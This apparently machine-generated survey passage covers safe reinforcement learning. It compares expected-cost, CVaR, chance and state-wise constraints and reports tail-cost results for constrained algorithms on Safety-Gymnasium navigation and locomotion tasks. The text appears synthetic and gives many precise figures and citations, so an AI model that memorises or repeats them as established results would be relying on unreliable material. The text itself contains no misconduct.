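Lowering the requirement from 98% to 70% increased the information gained almost fivefold, but the rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and gained the least. A constraint can't improve the best possible plan, but it helped here because the unconstrained explorer planned as if it could return from anywhere. These figures come from one map and measure knowledge of the terrain rather than state entropy, so the exact ratios may differ in other settings.

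A constraint can also stop an agent from acting even when an acceptable policy exists. The planners that Bagci and colleagues tested could always stand down, which satisfied every limit. Two of the five scenarios had a plan that destroyed targets without violations in testing. In those two scenarios, the five constrained methods that learned at all produced 30 policy-scenario combinations. Only three recommended such a plan, and 23 didn't commit to an attack. In one method, each violation suspended risky exploration for about 20 missions, so the learner rarely gathered enough evidence to approve a good plan. Across all scenarios, the best constrained method earned a mean reward of 0.581, compared with 0.686 for the unconstrained one. Nearly all of the difference came from missions the constrained method declined.

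Bagci and colleagues point out that the violation record alone can't show whether a learner failed to find an acceptable plan or none existed. A coverage-seeking agent that stays at its starting point has a perfect safety record, but its state entropy of zero shows that it hasn't explored.

### Choosing by the kind of harm

An expected-cost limit suits harm that people can repair and adds up across runs. If a crew can retrieve the robot undamaged for $100, its owner mainly cares about the total bill. At p = 1%, the bill for 1,000 runs averages $1,000, with a standard deviation of about $315, and savings on good runs pay for the bad ones. A tighter limit would reduce coverage to avoid a cost the owner can afford.

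If the owner can't absorb a single very large bill, CVaR is a better choice because it accounts for how bad the worst runs are, but it needs realistic prices for those runs. Chow and colleagues discount costs in their CVaR problem because financial and marketing applications often put more weight on current costs. They don't discount in their chance-constrained problem because in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one.

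A chance constraint suits failures that are all about equally bad, and it also helps when people can't agree on a price for failure. In the ravine example, it allows a 5% chance of failure whether retrieval costs $100 or $10,000.

Some harm builds up within a run and becomes irreversible at a threshold. For example, a car can drive until its battery is empty, but unused charge from one trip doesn't help a car that runs out on another. An almost-sure budget fits this case, with Δ set at or below the threshold.

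A state-wise constraint is the natural choice when a single step can cause irreversible harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limits, where a single violation can cause such damage. Averages over many runs are also much less meaningful in these cases, because the first failure ends the series. If nobody can retrieve the robot from the ravine, it completes an average of 99 runs under the expected-cost limit, 999 under CVaR and 19 under the chance constraint before it is lost.

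The case for accepting a small risk of final harm is that a complete ban may leave the agent unable to do anything, as with the rover at 100%. This case is strongest when whoever accepts the risk also bears the loss, as when a space agency risks its own rover. The designer should limit the total risk over the agent's whole working life, for example to a 1% chance of loss over 1,000 runs.

However, a coverage-seeking agent may use this allowance for deliberate visits instead of leaving it for accidents. If the designer knows the risks well enough, they can prevent this by banning every action with more than a one-in-100-million chance of entering the ravine. By the union bound, the total risk over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps is then at most 1%. The robot can still move around the plateau but can't jump into the ravine on purpose.

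## What has been measured in trained agents

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still have disastrous rare runs, but training may not produce such policies. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming used the same test to measure the worst runs of several standard algorithms. Their agents learned from a task reward and did not seek coverage for its own sake, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that do.

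### The worst runs in navigation tasks

The tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots. In PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, a simple robot has to reach a goal among hazards, and in PointButton1 it has to press the right button. Each run has a new layout, a limit of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for a million steps, tested it on 100 runs, and averaged the ten highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average, the CVaR at 10%, is at most 25.

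All five algorithms limit expected cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable weight on cost, like CEM's, to a standard learning method. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS apply the limit when they compute each policy update. The figures are averages over training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Average of worst 10% |
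| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
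| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of runs cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on average. But in eight of the nine rows, the mean cost over all runs is also over budget. The algorithms in those rows failed to enforce the limit on expected cost, so their worst runs are weak evidence of what that limit permits.

The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19 and an average cost of 139 in the worst tenth of runs. That tenth therefore accounted for about 73% of the total cost. CPO also earned little reward.

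Costs were even more concentrated in PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box. OQ-SAC, an algorithm Tetteh and Fleming built for the study, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. The worst-tenth average can't be more than ten times the mean, so the mean was presumably a little above 20 before rounding, and practically all the cost fell in a tenth of the runs. SAC-Lagrangian's costs were nearly as concentrated, with a mean of 8 and a worst-tenth average of 76.

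So trained agents can have a cost tail nearly as bad as their mean cost allows. However, both PointPush1 agents had a return of about zero, and OQ-SAC's tail varied widely between its three seeds (standard deviation 139). In a separate check of single OQ-SAC policies, the navigation runs with the highest cost accumulated violations over long stretches, which looks more like robots getting stuck in hazards than agents making good use of a budget.

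### Stronger constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of method that should control the tail better. They trained 38 different configurations, each with only one seed.

| Method | How it works | PointGoal1 runs | PointButton1 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility gating | Predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and mostly pursues reward only where it predicts none | 13 | 0 |
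| Budget as state | Adds the remaining budget to the state, and replaces reward with a penalty after overspending | 4 | 0 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | Adjusts the weight on cost using the costliest recent runs | 8 | 4 |
| Quantile critic | Predicts the distribution of future cost for each action, and penalizes its upper end | 4 | 5 |

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell toward zero, but the worst-tenth average on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, this average stayed between 200 and 420 at every setting.

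Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may occupy states the robot needs for its task. That could explain the loss of return, but not why the tail cost stayed so high. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stood still should incur no cost unless it started in a hazard. So there is probably a policy that keeps tail cost low but earns no return, and training didn't find it. The results are better evidence of a training failure than of an unavoidable conflict between safety and reward.

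The small amount of data behind the penalty probably contributed. The tail-driven multiplier used the ten most recent runs, so its 10% tail was a single run. One unlucky layout could therefore raise the weight on cost sharply, even if the policy hadn't changed.

Other experiments had more success. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for ten million steps with six seeds. Its method compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution the designer considers acceptable. If the costs fit that distribution well enough, the next update aims to increase reward. Otherwise, it aims only to reduce cost. The table gives the share of runs within a cost budget of 25 during the last fifth of training, and the average return on those runs.

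| Task | CPO: within budget | CPO: return | SteinGate: within budget | SteinGate: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% | 19.2 | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7% | 22.9 | 99.8% | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% | 47.2 | 99.2% | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% | 18.2 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

With SteinGate, nearly all runs stayed within the cost budget, and return fell by about half in the goal tasks but very little in the circle tasks. The share of runs within budget doesn't establish tail safety, because it leaves out how much the other runs cost. If the 1.3% of PointGoal1 runs that exceeded the budget cost 1,000 each, the worst tenth of runs could average about 150. SteinGate can't tell such runs from mild violations, since it treats every cost above the budget as equal to the budget.

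The budget-as-state method has also worked in a Car Goal task, where Sootla and colleagues recorded a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99% quantile of zero. All the cost therefore fell in at most 1% of runs, and the worst tenth of runs averaged 2.2. TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean of 16.65 and a 90% quantile of 51, so its worst tenth averaged at least 51. The task scores were similar, at 2.81 and 2.91. Tetteh and Fleming's failure with the method on PointGoal1 doesn't rule it out for navigation, because they tried only four configurations and the two studies used different robots and settings.

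### Locomotion

The results were much better in four of the locomotion tasks with a speed limit. The table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, and the budget is again 25. WCSAC is Yang's CVaR method, used here with its Gaussian critic.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 597 | 581 | 0 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 | 4.5 |
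| Walker2d | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 97 | 18 | 179.8 |

These are averages over seeds, which can hide a bad seed. OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on three tasks and with four of five seeds on Walker2d, where the fifth had a tail of 28.3. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe seed on every task. An agent with a safe tail can still perform its task badly. WCSAC's return on Ant was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

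OQ-SAC adapts ORAC, the optimistic exploration method of McCarthy and colleagues. It penalizes the upper end of the predicted cost distribution with a fixed weight for each task, so its training does not use the budget of 25 directly. On HalfCheetah, the weight was 25 and the robot earned about 3 units of reward per step, so speeding was hardly ever worthwhile.

Focusing on the tail was unnecessary here. When Tetteh and Fleming penalized mean predicted cost instead, the worst tenth averaged 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper. At means this low, the bound on CVaR guarantees a safe tail. They also trained SAC-Lagrangian with a stricter internal limit on expected cost. One seed became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10, and on Hopper with a limit of 5. A much tighter limit on the mean can therefore control the tail, provided the agent can still perform its task under that limit.

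Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast by how often a policy produces runs that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test runs per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget on every HalfCheetah run and 99.5% of Walker2d runs, with median returns above 2,900 on those runs. On PointGoal2, the safe runs earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of runs were both safe and highly rewarded. A running robot can stay just below the speed limit and still earn most of its reward, but a hazard may lie between a navigating robot and its goal.

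This explanation is plausible, but it partly restates the result. A tail-safe policy can exceed the budget on at most a tenth of its runs, so its mean return can stay high only if many of the runs within budget have high returns.

To look for a cause, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training OQ-SAC once for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Runs within budget | Return on those runs | Average of worst 10% |
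| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With eight hazards, the safe runs earned slightly more reward than the average run, so not every layout put safety and reward in conflict. With two hazards, 94% of runs were safe, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177. A high share of safe runs therefore doesn't guarantee a safe tail. No setting was tail-safe, and one seed per setting is too few to establish a trend.

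The comparison also can't separate task type from cost pattern, because the tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task. SteinGate's circle tasks suggest that navigation itself may not be the obstacle, since the robot gave up little return to stay within budget in those tasks, unlike in the goal tasks.

### The gap between written and trained constraints

A constraint restricts which policies count as solutions, but a training algorithm only moves the policy toward that set. Lagrangian methods do this through the weight λ on cost. If the policy stays fixed, λ(E[C] − d) is linear in λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the exact best response is then "bang-bang", with λ at zero when the policy is under budget and as large as possible when it is over. Practical algorithms change λ gradually, so it lags behind the policy.

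Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, linked the resulting oscillations to violations during training. They treated the usual update as a controller that responds to accumulated past error, and added terms for the current error and its rate of change. This improved results on their benchmark. But Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between this method and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

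Researchers were still proposing new methods for this problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce the oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability "a broadly recognized challenge" even with a single weight, and argues that learning a separate weight for each state makes it worse.

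The adjustable-weight method that Wolf and colleagues compared with Policy Gradient Penalty had the same problem and explored less reliably. In the cart task, 42% of its late policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 86% of those from the fixed penalty.

Stopping training at the wrong time can also leave a much worse policy. In one Ant run with an adjustable weight, Tetteh and Fleming logged a return of 2,715 after 688,000 training steps. The final policy had a return of −628, although its tail was safe. They fixed OQ-SAC's weight because of this result, though it came from a single seed.

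Published results often don't measure the tail of the cost distribution. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports aggregate reward and cost. Even these averages show that a constraint can work unevenly, with one multi-agent Lagrangian method having a mean cost of 0 on a simulated ant and 59.7 on a simulated swimmer. In November 2026, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* still judged compliance by mean cost and reported that all six of its settings met their budgets. CPO on PointGoal1 would also count as compliant by that measure.

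### Agents that seek varied observations

The closest evidence on coverage and safety together comes from teams of agents. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) introduced E2C, which rewards each agent for observations that are unusual within the current run. It uses a Lagrangian weight to limit expected cost, either for each agent or for the whole team. In the main experiments, simulated rovers had to meet at points of interest without colliding.

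E2C reduced unsafe behavior "by up to 50%," according to the paper. In the rover tasks, this means its average collision cost was about half that of MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method without a safety constraint. The results come from ten runs of each method, smoothed over the last hundred episodes. The paper doesn't report the cost of the worst runs.

Because the comparison method had no constraint, the reduction doesn't show that seeking varied observations makes agents safer. A better comparison is constrained MAPPO without an entropy bonus. In one setting with a tight limit, that method had slightly lower costs than E2C but did much worse at the task. Aydeniz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. In another set of tasks, they observed that constrained agents without E2C's reward stayed still early in training to avoid collisions. In these comparisons, the entropy reward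 helped mainly by keeping agents active under a constraint.

With the tight limit, a bonus for policy entropy gave the lowest task performance of the methods compared, and the weight on cost kept growing because the agents couldn't meet the limit. This fits the distinction between state and policy entropy, since random actions can cause collisions without taking the agent to new states.

E2C is only partly a test of coverage. In the rover tasks, its reward favors observations near valuable points, and in the locomotion tasks, it is added to the ordinary task reward. In three simpler environments, agents learned the task from the novelty reward alone. But the results for those environments are also averages, so they don't show whether collisions were spread across runs or concentrated in a few.

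### Do the results apply to coverage-seeking agents?

No published study appears to report the distribution of run costs for an agent trained to maximize state entropy. The studies of CEM and Policy Gradient Penalty come closest, but they don't report it either. Any conclusion about the tail of that distribution has to rely on theory and on agents with other objectives.

There is good reason to expect similar problems. CEM adjusts its weight on cost in much the same way as the Lagrangian methods, so it can also react late or settle on a bad policy. Rewarding coverage also gives the agent a reason to enter hazards just to visit them, and state entropy does not discourage concentrating those visits in a few runs.

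On the other hand, a coverage-seeking agent may stay safe more easily, because it has no particular goal behind the hazards and can avoid a small hazardous area with little loss of entropy, as in the 90/10 example. Yang and Spaan's PointGoal results also suggest this, at least for average cost. Safe runs with good coverage could therefore be as common as safe, fast runs in locomotion, unless the hazards block access to large parts of the map.

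The 4.4 to 18.2 range shouldn't be used as a forecast for coverage-seeking agents. The more general finding, that the tail can be severe even when the mean is within budget, depends much less on the objective and probably applies to them too.

Testing this would require a change to Tetteh and Fleming's procedure. They replaced each policy's random actions with its mean action, so the variation between their test runs came from the environment. A coverage-seeking agent may use random choices to spread its visits, and removing them could eliminate both the coverage and the rare bad runs. The test should keep those choices and record the cost of each complete run. It would also need more than 100 runs, because a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in 400 runs requires about 1,200.
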